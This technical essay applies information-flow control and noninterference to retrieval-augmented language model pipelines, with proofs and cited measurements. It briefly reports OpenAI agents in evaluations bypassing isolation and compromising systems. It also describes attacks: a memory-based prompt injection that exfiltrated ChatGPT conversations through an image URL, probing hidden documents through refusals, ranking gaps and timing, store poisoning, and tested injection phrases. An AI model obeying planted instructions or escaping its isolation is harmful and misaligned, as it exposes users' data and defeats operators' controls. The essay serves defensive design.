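# Enforcing information-flow policies such as noninterference in language model pipelines with retrieval

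## Retrieval pipelines, reader labels and noninterference

Retrieval-augmented generation uses a language model and a collection of documents to answer questions. Software searches the collection for passages relevant to the question, copies them into the model's prompt and returns the text the model generates. The collection may be public, like Wikipedia, or private, like the hospital patient records that *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example.

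People who can query a private collection are rarely allowed to read all of it. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security, regulates where data may go after a program has read it, even if the program has changed the data. The field took shape in the 1970s, and its older results apply to some parts of a retrieval pipeline better than others. A filter that keeps a document away from the model can carry an exact guarantee. Once the document is in the prompt, the model may quote it, paraphrase it, merge it with others or merely let it influence a recommendation, and it is seldom possible to tell reliably from the answer alone which of these happened.

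### From stored text to answer

Much of the processing in a retrieval pipeline happens before a user submits a query. Software splits each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The vectors are stored in an index, usually a vector database, each with a pointer back to its text.

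When a question q arrives, the pipeline also converts it into a vector. A retriever scores every stored chunk by how similar its vector is to the question's and keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. Arzanipour and colleagues write this step as R(q, D) → D_q, where D is the whole store and D_q is the set of retrieved chunks. The pipeline then combines q and D_q with the operator's instructions and any earlier conversation to form the context, which is all the text the model receives for one call. The model generates an answer y = G(q, D_q), drawing on both the context and what it learned in training.

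In a retrieval pipeline, documents stay outside the model's weights, so each can keep its own list of permitted readers. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) compares this with training a model on the documents. A model trained on a whole private corpus may reproduce any of it, so only people with access to everything could safely use that model. Training a separate model for every group of users avoids the leak, but the number of groups grows exponentially, from seven for three people to 1,023 for ten. A retrieval pipeline needs only one model, trained on public data, and checks permissions at query time, so revoking someone's access to a file requires no retraining.

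### Four documents and three people

Suppose a firm's assistant has four documents in its store, and three employees use it.

| Document | Contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Description of a building project | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| D2 | The project's budget, £400,000 | Alice, Bob |
| D3 | Alice's notes on cancelling the project | Alice |
| D4 | A contractor's quotation, £450,000 | Alice, Carol |

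The right-hand column holds each document's reader label, the set of people allowed to read it. Alice asks whether the project can afford the contractor. The retriever returns D2 and D4, and the model answers that the contractor is too expensive. The answer contains no figures or phrases from either document, but Bob, who knows the budget, could work out that the quotation exceeds £400,000. Carol, who knows the quotation, could work out that the budget is below £450,000. Each would learn something from a document they are not allowed to read, so only Alice may read the answer.

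Bob might also probe the assistant deliberately by asking whether anyone has discussed cancelling the project, a question whose best match is D3. If the assistant refuses only when such a document exists, he learns nearly as much from a refusal as from an answer. Arzanipour and colleagues describe the same attack on a medical assistant. An attacker asks it questions to find out whether a particular diagnosis appears in the index, and may learn something about a named patient without receiving the record.

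Carol may see the answer about the contractor without asking for it, if Alice pastes it into an email and Carol is one of the recipients. Wutschitz and colleagues raise this case for an assistant that helps to draft emails. The recipient may lack access to some of the sources, so the sender has to decide whether to share the text anyway. Deliberately releasing it is a declassification. Alice is entitled to make that decision, but she can only make it sensibly if she knows which documents went into the answer, and here the retriever picked them for her.

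An outsider with no account can also get text into the store through a web page that the pipeline indexes, an attachment or a shared file. The planted text may contain instructions meant for the model, an attack called prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT's app for macOS. The app saved instructions hidden in a document or website to its stored "Memories". From then on, it sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. Permission checks would not have prevented this, because the app was allowed to read the conversations and the user was allowed to read the planted document.

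### Why file permissions stop short

A file permission determines whether a person may open a file. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most access-control mechanisms control this immediate access but not the paths that information can follow afterwards. Alice's permission to open D4 does not restrict what she, or a program running on her behalf, then writes elsewhere. Studying the permissions more closely does not always reveal where information can go. Denning cites a proof, which she thought mainly of theoretical interest, that in a general model of access rights it may be undecidable whether a right to some object will ever leak to a given process.

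Recent attacks support her view. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven real attacks on AI agents by the security principles they violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, and only three involved a failure to check every request. The sample is hand-picked, and the targets were agents with tools, which can do more harm than a plain question-answering pipeline, so the proportions don't estimate how often each failure occurs.

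Denning's remedy was to attach a security class to data and keep it attached as the data moves. Her model has a relation that specifies which classes information may flow to from each class, and an operator that combines any two classes into the class of a result computed from data in both. The operator ignores which function produced the result, so a sum, a copy and a comparison of the same two values all get the same class. This makes Denning's model unusually well suited to language models, because nobody can write down the function a language model computes in a form that would support finer distinctions.

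With reader labels, information may flow only towards data with the same readers or fewer, and the combining operator is intersection: data derived from several sources may go only to people who may read all of them. For the answer about the contractor, {Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice}. Two conditions in Denning's paper lead to this rule:

- Information must be able to flow from each source into the result, since otherwise the computation itself would be illegal. The result's label therefore cannot include anyone whom a source's label excludes.
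- A recipient who may have each source separately may also have the result, because he could collect the sources one by one and do the computation himself. The result's label therefore cannot leave out anyone who appears on all of the sources' labels.

Only the intersection satisfies both. The eight possible sets of readers drawn from Alice, Bob and Carol form a lattice, which is an ordered set where any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. In the 1976 paper, sets combine by union because the example labels data by subject, such as medical or financial, and a list of subjects grows as data accumulate, while a list of permitted readers shrinks.

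The same calculation applies when people use the assistant together. Wutschitz and colleagues allow a group to draw only on documents that every member may read, so a chat between Bob and Carol can use only D1, even if Alice joins. The calculation also applies to saved answers. If Alice saves the answer about the contractor as a new document, D5, its label is {Alice}, and anything the pipeline later builds from D5 has the same restriction.

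Conservative labelling gives the output the combined label of everything in the context, including documents that did not affect the answer. As a result, it sometimes withholds text from people who could safely have read it.

### Comparing two runs

Reader labels specify who may read what, but they don't define what it means for a system to obey them. This is especially unclear when a system leaks information through a refusal or a shift of emphasis, without copying a sentence. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provides a definition that doesn't require tracing information through the system's internals. Alice does not interfere with Bob if nothing she does affects what Bob sees. For every possible sequence of commands from all the system's users, what Bob sees at the end must be the same as what he would see if Alice's commands were deleted and the rest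 were run.

In one of their examples, a file does not exist at the start. If other people's commands for creating, changing and deleting the file do not interfere with Bob, he will always get the reply that there is no such file, whatever the others have done. Noninterference thus hides whether a document exists as well as what it contains.

Wutschitz and colleagues adapt the definition to retrieval pipelines by varying the documents instead of the commands, which is more natural there. Suppose Bob asks his question about cancellation twice. The first time, the store is the one in the table. The second time, D1 and D2 are the same, but D3 and D4 have different contents or are missing. If the pipeline satisfies noninterference, Bob cannot tell the difference. A pipeline that refuses to answer only when D3 exists violates noninterference, as does one whose answer paraphrases D3, even beyond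 recognition. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two identical runs can produce different text. The definition then compares the probability of each possible answer under the two stores, and the property is called probabilistic noninterference.

Goguen and Meseguer assume that one output function captures everything the system gives a user. In a pipeline, that would have to include error messages, lists of sources and perhaps response time. Denning left out covert channels, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside whatever a user can infer from information he is entitled to have. If Bob deduces the contractor's price from the budget and his knowledge of the building trade, that does not count as interference.

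A pipeline's designers can look for violations of noninterference by testing, but they can't run every question against every pair of stores. To establish noninterference, they need a proof about the program.

### The component that does the checking

Such a proof is only feasible if the part of the system that it concerns is small. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked to plan research on shared computers. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to use one machine, and the panel took the chief danger to be a malicious user with a legitimate account. Its proposed defence was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

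- No one can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing, which Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates with being capable of proof.

The panel checked a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system's supervisor acted for that user. If the supervisor is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

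A language model does worse because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that no one can check as they would a short program, and because anyone who gets text into the context can influence it. A prompt instruction to keep D3 from Bob is therefore not a reference monitor, however often the model follows it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce policy outside it. The paper also counts the model among the monitor's possible attackers, citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with some safeguards reduced, bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

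Retrieval is a good point for a monitor to control access, because ordinary code does the fetching. Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible even on the hardware of 1972, provided that the monitor was part of the system, that it checked all references to the database and that users could do nothing except query. The remaining risk was that someone had planted a trapdoor in the underlying software. A retrieval pipeline can work the same way. Code between the store and the model compares each chunk's reader label with the identity of the person asking, and withholds any chunk that person may not read. The guarantee then depends on a trusted base, the components that must work correctly for it to hold. These include the code, the labels and the login system that establishes who is asking. Anderson took the login system for granted and left it to other safeguards.

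A monitor in that position controls what enters the context. It allows Alice's question about the contractor because she may read both D2 and D4. Neither Bob nor Carol may have the answer, but it can leave through an email, a web request or a shared screen. These exits, which security engineers call sinks, need their own check. Assessing whether a retrieval pipeline keeps its documents confidential therefore requires asking both whether forbidden data can reach the context and where text generated from permitted data may go.

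## Stating the policy and labelling the documents

To make the comparison of two stores exact, Wutschitz and colleagues first define what a group of people may read. They write ℓ(d) for the reader label of a document d. If D is the store and U is the group that will see the answer, the part of the store open to U is

D_U = {d ∈ D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}.

A document is in D_U only if every member of U is on its label. The pipeline is a function f of the question q, the store D and the group U, with a random output. It satisfies probabilistic noninterference if, for every q, every U, every pair of stores D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

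D_U = D′_U ⇒ Pr[f(q, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(q, D′, U) ∈ S].

The condition on the left holds when U can read the same documents in both stores, even if the other documents differ. The equation on the right then requires each set of outputs S to have the same probability with either store. S can be a single sentence, all answers that mention cancellation, or all refusals.

For Bob, D_{Bob} = {D1, D2}. Let D be the store with all four documents and D′ the same store without D3, Alice's notes on cancelling the project. Suppose the pipeline refuses Bob's question about cancellation with probability 0.9 when the store is D and 0.1 when it is D′. If S is the set of refusals, the two probabilities differ, so the pipeline fails the definition, which a single such combination of question, stores and outputs is enough to violate. Alice may read all four documents, so the definition lets her answers depend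 on any of them.

A pipeline satisfies the definition if it computes its answer from q and D_U alone, so that f(q, D, U) = g(q, D_U). Two stores with the same D_U then give g the same input and therefore the same distribution of outputs. This holds however the model behaves. Wutschitz and colleagues even let the attacker have the model's parameters and submit any query, provided that the attacker can log in only under their own identity. Differential privacy relaxes the definition's equality to a bound on how far the two probabilities may differ.

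### What the policy has to settle

Whoever states the policy decides which signals besides the answer's text, such as citations and delays, count as the output of f. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated attacker chose its next question using each reply's text and length, along with any refusals and redactions. A guarantee about text alone would not cover the other signals. Including response time makes the policy much harder to meet, because a search can take longer when the store holds more documents. Some proofs also ignore whether a run finishes, and so establish only termination-insensitive noninterference. Explicit secrecy is weaker still, since it forbids copying secrets directly but permits a refusal that reveals something about them.

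The policy must also specify whether a document's existence is secret. Arzanipour and colleagues define this kind of secrecy through a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to include a particular document d* in the store. The attacker asks a question, receives the answer along with d* itself, and guesses whether d* is in the store. The store is private if no efficient attacker can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half. Because the attacker is given d*, the definition protects only its presence in the store, not its content. The definition also ignores permissions, so it would require hiding the presence of D2 even from Bob, who is allowed to open it.

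Noninterference hides the existence of D3 from Bob, but a firm may want him to know that the file exists and that he can ask Alice for access. The firm can then weaken the definition by comparing only stores that differ in the text of the forbidden documents, not in which forbidden documents they contain.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks each of an organisation's documents against a written policy before it reaches the assistant. When the gate denies a document, the system can withhold it silently or tell the model why. Telling the model reveals that a forbidden record exists, and the answer may then depend on that fact.

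The audience U must also be fixed before f runs, because f needs it as an input. Suppose Alice asks about the contractor in a private chat and adds Bob an hour later. The pipeline computed the answer for U = {Alice}, so the definition doesn't cover Bob. The policy has to specify whether newcomers see the history and, if they do, who may declassify it. It also needs a rule for the question, because q is the same in both runs and noninterference therefore doesn't protect what Alice types. If she pastes the contractor's price into a question in a shared chat, everyone there can read it. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore have the output inherit restrictions from the question as well as from the documents.

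### Why one answer can't show compliance

Suppose Bob gets the reply that nobody has discussed cancelling the project. A pipeline that never read D3 could produce this reply, and so could one that read D3 and followed an instruction to deny its existence. Telling the two apart requires knowing how likely the reply would have been without D3, which depends on runs that did not take place. A page of Alice's notes in the answer would be strong evidence of a violation, but an innocent-looking answer cannot establish that the pipeline complies.

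Clarkson and Schneider coined the term hyperproperties for requirements of this kind, which apply to sets of runs rather than to individual runs. A reference monitor observes only the run in progress, and can stop it. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a requirement only if every violation becomes visible at some definite point in that run. A monitor can enforce the rule that no request from Bob reads D3, because the violation happens at the moment of reading. It can't enforce the rule that Bob's answer must be as likely as it would have been without D3, because checking that rule requires comparing different runs.

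Designers therefore give the monitor a stricter rule that implies noninterference: the code answering for U must read nothing outside D_U. This rule also forbids harmless reads. For example, the monitor would stop a pipeline that loaded D3 and discarded it without any observable effect, even though that pipeline would satisfy noninterference.

A rule that only requires the monitor to keep forbidden chunks out of the context may still let a forbidden document influence which permitted chunks the retriever selects, or their order. Thornton and colleagues point out that a ranking computed over sensitive documents before the permission check can reveal something about those documents.

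### Documents, chunks and copies

Every guarantee of this kind depends on D_U, and so on the labels. Large organisations rarely write labels as lists of names. In the clinic that Thornton and colleagues use as their example, a document's label gives the roles that may receive it and one of seven sensitivity tiers. A separate record shows which patients each member of staff is responsible for. A doctor can receive a patient's chart only if the doctor has a permitted role, is assigned to that patient, and is acting as a doctor at the time rather than as an administrator. The reader label ℓ(d) is the set of people who pass all these checks, so it can change when a nurse takes on a new patient, even if the document stays the same.

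The simplest way to label chunks is to give each one the label of the document it came from. Thoughtworks' *Role-based contextual isolation in RAG* (2026) recommends attaching role permissions to every chunk during indexing, so that the search engine can filter on them. Chunk labels can be finer than document labels. Thornton and colleagues label whole documents, so the billing clerk gets either all or none of a record that contains both a diagnosis and a billing code. If D1, the building firm's project description, had one paragraph about the budget, a firm using document labels would have to hide the whole description from Carol to keep that paragraph from her. Chunk labels would let her read the rest, but someone would have to label the parts separately. A chunk that contained both open and restricted text would need the intersection of the two labels.

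Summaries, translations and saved answers need labels computed from their sources. A file system that gives each new file its folder's permissions won't do this. Sources are also easy to overlook. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for Korean car engineers that sends some questions to GPT-4o, an outside model, and indexes the background documents GPT-4o writes for later use. In a test with 135 questions, the system cleared only 34 for sending, but 38 retrieved at least one GPT-4o document because documents written for earlier questions stayed in the store. The paper presents this reuse as a benefit, and for a single team it probably is. But in a store with reader labels, each of those documents should carry the label of the question it derives from.

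### Revoking access

The definition uses the labels in force when someone asks a question, and Wutschitz and colleagues assume that changes take effect instantly. An index that copies permissions when it stores a chunk can break this assumption. If Alice removes Carol from D4 at noon and the index updates its copies at midnight, then for twelve hours Carol can still ask the assistant about the quotation, and the monitor will approve every request. Checking the current permission at query time prevents this but requires extra lookups.

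When a user loses access to a document, the system must also update the labels of documents derived from it. D5, Alice's saved answer about the contractor, has the label {Alice}. Suppose Alice then loses access to D4, leaving Carol as its only reader. The correct label for D5 is now {Alice, Bob} ∩ {Carol}, which is empty, so nobody may read it, although the system cannot control what Alice remembers. The system can compute the new label only if it recorded that D5 came from D2 and D4.

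Organisations also withdraw documents from everyone, for example when a policy lapses. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports tests of AI agents whose long-term memory still held revoked entries. On two exposed memory systems, the agents took the unsafe action in 468 of 540 runs involving revoked policies when the prompt contained no relevant rule. In other scenarios, where the prompt contained a rule against the action, they took it in 116 of 900 runs. Because the scenarios differed, the gap doesn't measure the rule's effect. Filtering at retrieval reduced both counts to zero, which suggests that a revocation should change what the retriever returns, not just the instructions in the prompt.

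### Labels written by a model

A firm with a large unlabelled archive may want a language model to label it. Thornton and colleagues tested this with 105 synthetic clinical documents and 24 fictional people. Their gate made 2,520 decisions, one for each pairing of person and document, about whether the person could receive the document. With handwritten labels, it permitted 259 deliveries and denied 2,261, exactly as the policy required. They then kept the gate but used labels written by six models, one of which they ran in two settings. Each model saw the document's title, type, subject and full text, along with guidance on which roles need which categories of record.

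| Model | Role lists that matched the policy | Forbidden deliveries permitted | Legitimate deliveries blocked | Decisions that varied over five labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, extended thinking off | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
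| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models made between 0.4% and 2.8% of the deliveries the policy forbids and blocked between 10% and 39% of those it permits. GPT-5.4 leaked the least, largely because it withheld so much.

The models were better at classifying documents than at deciding who should have access to them. They chose the right sensitivity tier for 78% to 86% of documents, and when the researchers restored the correct labels one field at a time, they traced every wrong decision to the list of permitted roles. Thornton and colleagues' explanation is that a document's content does not determine its readers. A clinical note is easy to recognise, for example, but its text may not show whether the clinic lets billing staff read such notes. I expect this to remain true for more capable models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini matched 80% of the lists.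 The text and the guidance together must have been enough to determine most of them.

One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. The variation between labellings doesn't depend on the reference labels. Opus 4.8 labelled the same documents five times with the same request, and the number of forbidden deliveries its labels permitted ranged from 34 to 57. Taking a majority vote over the five labellings did not reliably help. For Sonnet 5, the majority labels permitted 66 forbidden deliveries, more than any single labelling had. The Anthropic models ran with their default sampling, which may explain some of their variation, but the OpenAI models also varied with randomness set as low as the service allowed.

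Other systems have a model judge each request as it arrives. In *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's role and question, decides whether to block the question, and later checks the answer in the same way. The test used spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each restricted to certain character classes, and 389 questions, 261 of which the system should have blocked. The best model reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89, where F1 combines the share of forbidden questions a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. A static filter that matched roles against document tags reached 91% and 0.93. Blocking every question would have given 67% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.80. ARBITER let through about 9% of the questions it should have blocked, and the static filter about 2%.

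Some of the static filter's errors would not violate noninterference. The model sometimes answered a forbidden question from its general knowledge of the game, and it could have given the same answer with an empty store. Lorenzo and colleagues were enforcing a policy that limits which subjects a user may hear about, and no document filter can guarantee that such a policy holds.

Byun and colleagues trained a small model to label each question as confidential or safe to send to GPT-4o. It caught 99.01% of the confidential questions that named a confidential project. Its recall fell to 74.35% on a test set that mixed these with confidential questions containing no project name. The published figures imply that it caught only 42 of the 90 questions without names. A human expert's recall on the mixed set was only slightly higher, at 76.44%, so a larger model might not solve the problem.

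Thornton and colleagues suggest having a model draft the descriptive fields and an accountable person approve the list of readers. They have not yet tested this arrangement.

### When a label is wrong

Suppose someone mislabels D3, Alice's notes, as {Alice, Bob}. Then D_{Bob} becomes {D1, D2, D3}, so any two stores that agree on D_{Bob} contain the same version of the notes. A pipeline can therefore show Bob the notes and still satisfy the definition. The proof that f(q, D, U) = g(q, D_U) implies noninterference still holds, because it applies to any label function ℓ, whether or not ℓ lists the right readers.

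Liu and colleagues measured the effect of labelling errors in a test store of 192 documents. With correct labels, their filter kept out every target document that the user was forbidden to read. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the filter treated unlabelled documents as open, 12.5% of the forbidden targets got through, and the models copied long passages from most or all of them. Wrong labels let through the same share. Treating unlabelled documents as closed eliminated the leaks from missing labels but slightly lowered the quality of ordinary answers. It doesn't help with wrong labels, because the filter can't recognise them.

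An attacker can also exploit labels by quietly giving a victim permission to read a document full of false information, which the victim's assistant then retrieves as a legitimate source. Wutschitz and colleagues, who describe this attack, propose a second label that records where a document came from, so that users can restrict the assistant to sources they trust. The same definition then applies to integrity, so changing a document from an untrusted source must not change the answer.

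## Filtering documents before they are ranked

With labels in place, ordinary code can compute D_U, the part of the store that everyone who will see the answer is allowed to read. Pre-filtering computes D_U before ranking, so the retriever searches only those documents. Post-filtering ranks the whole store and then removes forbidden documents from the results. Both designs keep the text of D3, Alice's notes on cancelling the project, out of Bob's context, but only pre-filtering gives noninterference.

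### The proof

Take two stores D and D′ with D_U = D′_U, and let the group U put the same question q to each.

1. The filter reads the store, the labels and the identity of U, and passes on the permitted documents. By assumption, these are the same in both runs.
2. The retriever scores the permitted documents against q and keeps the best k chunks. It has the same inputs in both runs, so it returns the same chunks in the same order. If it breaks ties at random, each possible list has the same probability.
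3. The pipeline combines those chunks with q and the operator's instructions, which gives each possible context the same probability in both runs.
4. The model generates an answer from the context and its parameters. The parameters are also the same, because nobody used the protected documents to train the model. Every set S of possible answers therefore has the same probability with D as with D′.

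Steps 2 to 4 make up the function g(q, D_U) that Wutschitz and colleagues use.

Even if the model quotes, paraphrases or recombines the documents, Bob's answer depends only on documents he may read. The model might guess the contractor's price, but it would guess the same figure just as often if D4 had never existed. Bob can't get around the filter with a clever prompt, because nothing he types changes D_U.

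The argument extends to a whole conversation, even if Bob adapts each question to the last answer. The first answer Bob receives has the same distribution with either store. His next question depends on that answer and on what he already knew, so the question and its reply also have the same distribution. Repeating this step covers a conversation of any length.

The proof has four premises:

- **Correct labels.** The label function lists the right readers, and the login system identifies U correctly.
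- **No bypass.** Every route from the store to the context passes through the filter, including any tool the model can call to fetch more text.
- **A clean model.** Changing the hidden documents would not change the parameters of the language model, the embedding model or any model that reorders the results.
- **No other shared state.** Nothing else the pipeline reads, such as a cache of earlier answers, depends on documents outside D_U.

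Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, make similar assumptions for OGX, an open-source framework that serves several tenants (customers or departments that may not see each other's data) from shared infrastructure. They assume that the login system maps each user to the right tenant, that ownership labels never change after indexing and that the database applies filters correctly. They treat the model as untrusted and assume it may leak anything in its context. Their guarantee covers neither what the model learned in pretraining nor attacks that use response time.

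Excluding response time matters in practice because response time can reveal the size of the store. When Arceo and Narsing tested a database that filters after searching, a search took 3.79 milliseconds with 100 chunks in the store and 11.43 milliseconds with 50,000. To prevent this leak, a designer would have to make the search time depend only on D_U or pad every response to a fixed duration.

### What a missing result reveals

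Suppose that a pipeline uses post-filtering with k = 3, and Bob asks whether anyone has discussed cancelling the project.

| | Store with all four documents | Store without D3 and D4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top results before filtering | D3, D4, D2 | D2, D1 |
| Results Bob may read | D2 | D2, D1 |

D_{Bob} is {D1, D2} in both columns, so noninterference requires the same distribution of answers in both. But only one context includes D1. With D1, the model can describe the building, and a list of sources would have two entries instead of one.

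Bob knows that D1 exists and may know that the assistant retrieves three chunks at a time. If only D2 comes back, he can infer that two documents he can't read match his question better than D1, the project description. He can then ask about redundancies or a lawsuit and check whether D1 disappears again. A scan of the answers for phrases from D3 would find nothing, because D3's text never reached the model.

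If Bob can add documents to the store, he can estimate more precisely how closely the hidden documents match a phrase of his choice. He writes a short note about cancellation, asks a matching question and checks whether the note is returned. It is left out only when at least three documents score higher, so he can refine his estimate by rewording the note.

The usual remedy for missing results is to fetch extra candidates. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of an open-source permission system, suggests requesting two or three times as many as the pipeline needs. Fetching six candidates would fix the example, since the store has only four documents, but in a larger store six hidden documents could outrank D1. With exact search, post-filtering is sure to match pre-filtering only if the candidates include k permitted chunks or cover the whole store. A program could keep fetching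 until one of these conditions holds. Bob would then get the right chunks, but he might wait longer when many hidden documents match his question.

Arceo and Narsing measured how badly retrieval can fail when a pipeline fetches a fixed multiple of the chunks it needs, in their case five times as many, and then removes those belonging to other tenants. They report Recall@5, the share of the five best permitted chunks that the search returned.

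| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Other tenants' chunks had filled nearly all the places in the ranking. Arceo and Narsing consider this a loss of recall, not of security, because the user received no forbidden chunk. Under noninterference it is also a security failure, because the hidden documents almost entirely determined what the user received.

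### Statistics computed over the whole store

Hidden documents can affect the ranking of the others even when they are not candidates themselves. Many pipelines combine vector search with keyword search, which gives more weight to rare words. A common weight for a word w is log(N/n_w), where N is the number of documents in the store, including hidden ones, and n_w is the number of those that contain w.

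Suppose Bob searches for "contractor budget". Of the two documents he may read, D1 contains only the word "contractor" and D2 only the word "budget". We now compare two versions of the hidden documents, using natural logarithms.

| | Weight of "contractor" | Weight of "budget" | Bob's top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 and D4 mention only the contractor | log(4/3) = 0.29 | log(4/1) = 1.39 | D2 |
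| D3 and D4 mention only the budget | log(4/1) = 1.39 | log(4/3) = 0.29 | D1 |

If the pipeline keeps one result, Bob's context contains D2 in one case and D1 in the other. The retriever still fails noninterference, even though the filter removed D3 and D4 before ranking and D_{Bob} is the same in both rows. Step 2 of the proof no longer holds because the counts N and n_w are extra inputs that depend on hidden documents.

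The leak is larger if the interface displays scores. Bob can upload a document containing the word "redundancies" and read the word's weight from that document's score. If he knows N, he can calculate how many other documents contain the word. Real search engines use more elaborate formulas. BM25, a standard one, also uses the average document length, which hidden documents can change too.

A pipeline can avoid this leak by computing its statistics over D_U, but it then needs separate statistics for each group of readers. It can also take the weights from a fixed public collection of text, which makes them constants but may make ranking less accurate for specialised vocabulary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that the embedding of a document the user can't read not influence that user's results. Noninterference extends this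 rule to word counts, popularity scores and anything else in the ranking formula.

### The cost of searching only permitted vectors

The simplest way to search D_U is to compare the question's vector with every permitted vector. This gives exact results but is slow with millions of vectors, so large stores use approximate search. A widely used index called HNSW links each vector to some of its near neighbours, and a search follows these links towards vectors closer to the question. The search examines a small part of the store and occasionally misses a good match.

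Permissions make a vector index less efficient. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) compares the two simplest designs for role-based permissions. One shared index with post-filtering stores each vector once, but most of the search effort goes to vectors the user's role can't read, and the search misses permitted ones unless it fetches extra candidates. Separate indexes for each role need no filtering, but a vector that ten roles may read is stored ten times.

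Several systems try to improve filtered search while keeping the small size of a shared index. A search that skips forbidden vectors can fail to reach a permitted one, because the links to it may all run through forbidden ones. Filtered-DiskANN adds links that take labels into account, so the search stays close to permitted vectors. ACORN gives each vector a longer list of neighbours so that enough links remain after filtering.

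These designs improve recall, but the proof does not hold for a graph built from the whole store. Adding D3 to the store can change D1's links, and therefore whether an approximate search finds D1. Bob would probably find this effect much harder to exploit than a missing result, but the search results can still depend on D3.

The proof holds for approximate search if the pipeline builds one index for each distinct reader label. The example has four labels: {Alice, Bob, Carol}, {Alice, Bob}, {Alice} and {Alice, Carol}. For Bob's question, the pipeline searches the two indexes whose labels include him and merges the results by similarity. These indexes contain only documents he may read, so even the errors of the approximate search depend only on D_{Bob}. The system stores each vector once. This works well when a few roles determine everyone's permissions. In a firm where people share files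 one at a time, there could be almost as many labels as files, and the pipeline would have to search many tiny indexes for each question.

*Don't Stir the Pot!* also discusses HoneyBee, a system that chooses partitions to balance storage against speed. The paper finds that a shared index with post-filtering is faster for a role allowed to read most of the store. Tuning for speed alone would therefore favour post-filtering for senior staff, who may be barred only from a firm's most sensitive files.

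Other designs build permissions into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform embeddings differently for each access policy, for instance by rotating them. This keeps questions and documents under the same policy comparable and separates those under different policies, which reduces the need for metadata filters during the search. But a low similarity score does not exclude a chunk, so a retriever that must return k chunks could still return a forbidden one if too few permitted chunks were available. Noninterference would therefore also require an explicit check.

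### Measurements with several tenants

Arceo and Narsing tested a permission check on a shared store, using 300 synthetic documents they created for three tenants. The documents covered finance, engineering and law, with some overlap in topics. In each configuration, the researchers ran 300 probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. Without the check, between 98% and 100% of probes returned at least one chunk belonging to another tenant, while none did with the check.

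The high rate is unsurprising because the probes asked for other tenants' documents and the retriever ranked by relevance. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions leak. Finding no leaks in 300 probes is, on its own, compatible with a true leak rate of about 1%. The claim that no query can return a forbidden chunk rests on the assumptions about labels, logins and filters, and the test checks that the software behaves as assumed.

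The same study tested 90 prompt injections, such as instructions to ignore the rules or pretend to be someone else. Without the filter, 72 retrieved another tenant's data when the client controlled the pipeline, and 56 did when the server controlled it. With the filter, all 90 failed. The filter uses the user's identity and the document's label, so instructions in the question don't affect it.

Where the permission check runs matters even when the measured leakage is zero. If the user's own software requests the filtered search, a modified client can request an unfiltered one. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the whole sequence of searches and model calls on the server. This added about three seconds to each answer in their tests. The permission check itself added only about 19 milliseconds, most of it spent contacting the login server.

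Liu and colleagues report that, in Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), post-filtering, which checks permissions after retrieval, exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. Arceo and Narsing's post-filter returned no forbidden chunks, but the two studies probably counted different events. A working filter between the search and the prompt keeps forbidden text out of the context, so an exposure rate of 86.1% implies that the forbidden text reached some component before the check. The severity depends on which component received the text and whether it stored or forwarded it.

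Checking permissions inside the database reduces the number of components that receive forbidden text. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. In one, a program searched the vectors, looked up permissions separately and merged the results. In the other, a single query to a PostgreSQL database handled both similarity and permissions. Over 1,000 queries, the leak rate was 0.2% for the split design and 0% for the single query. Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the kinds of filtering bugs that occur in application code, so the 0.2% depends on which bugs they chose.

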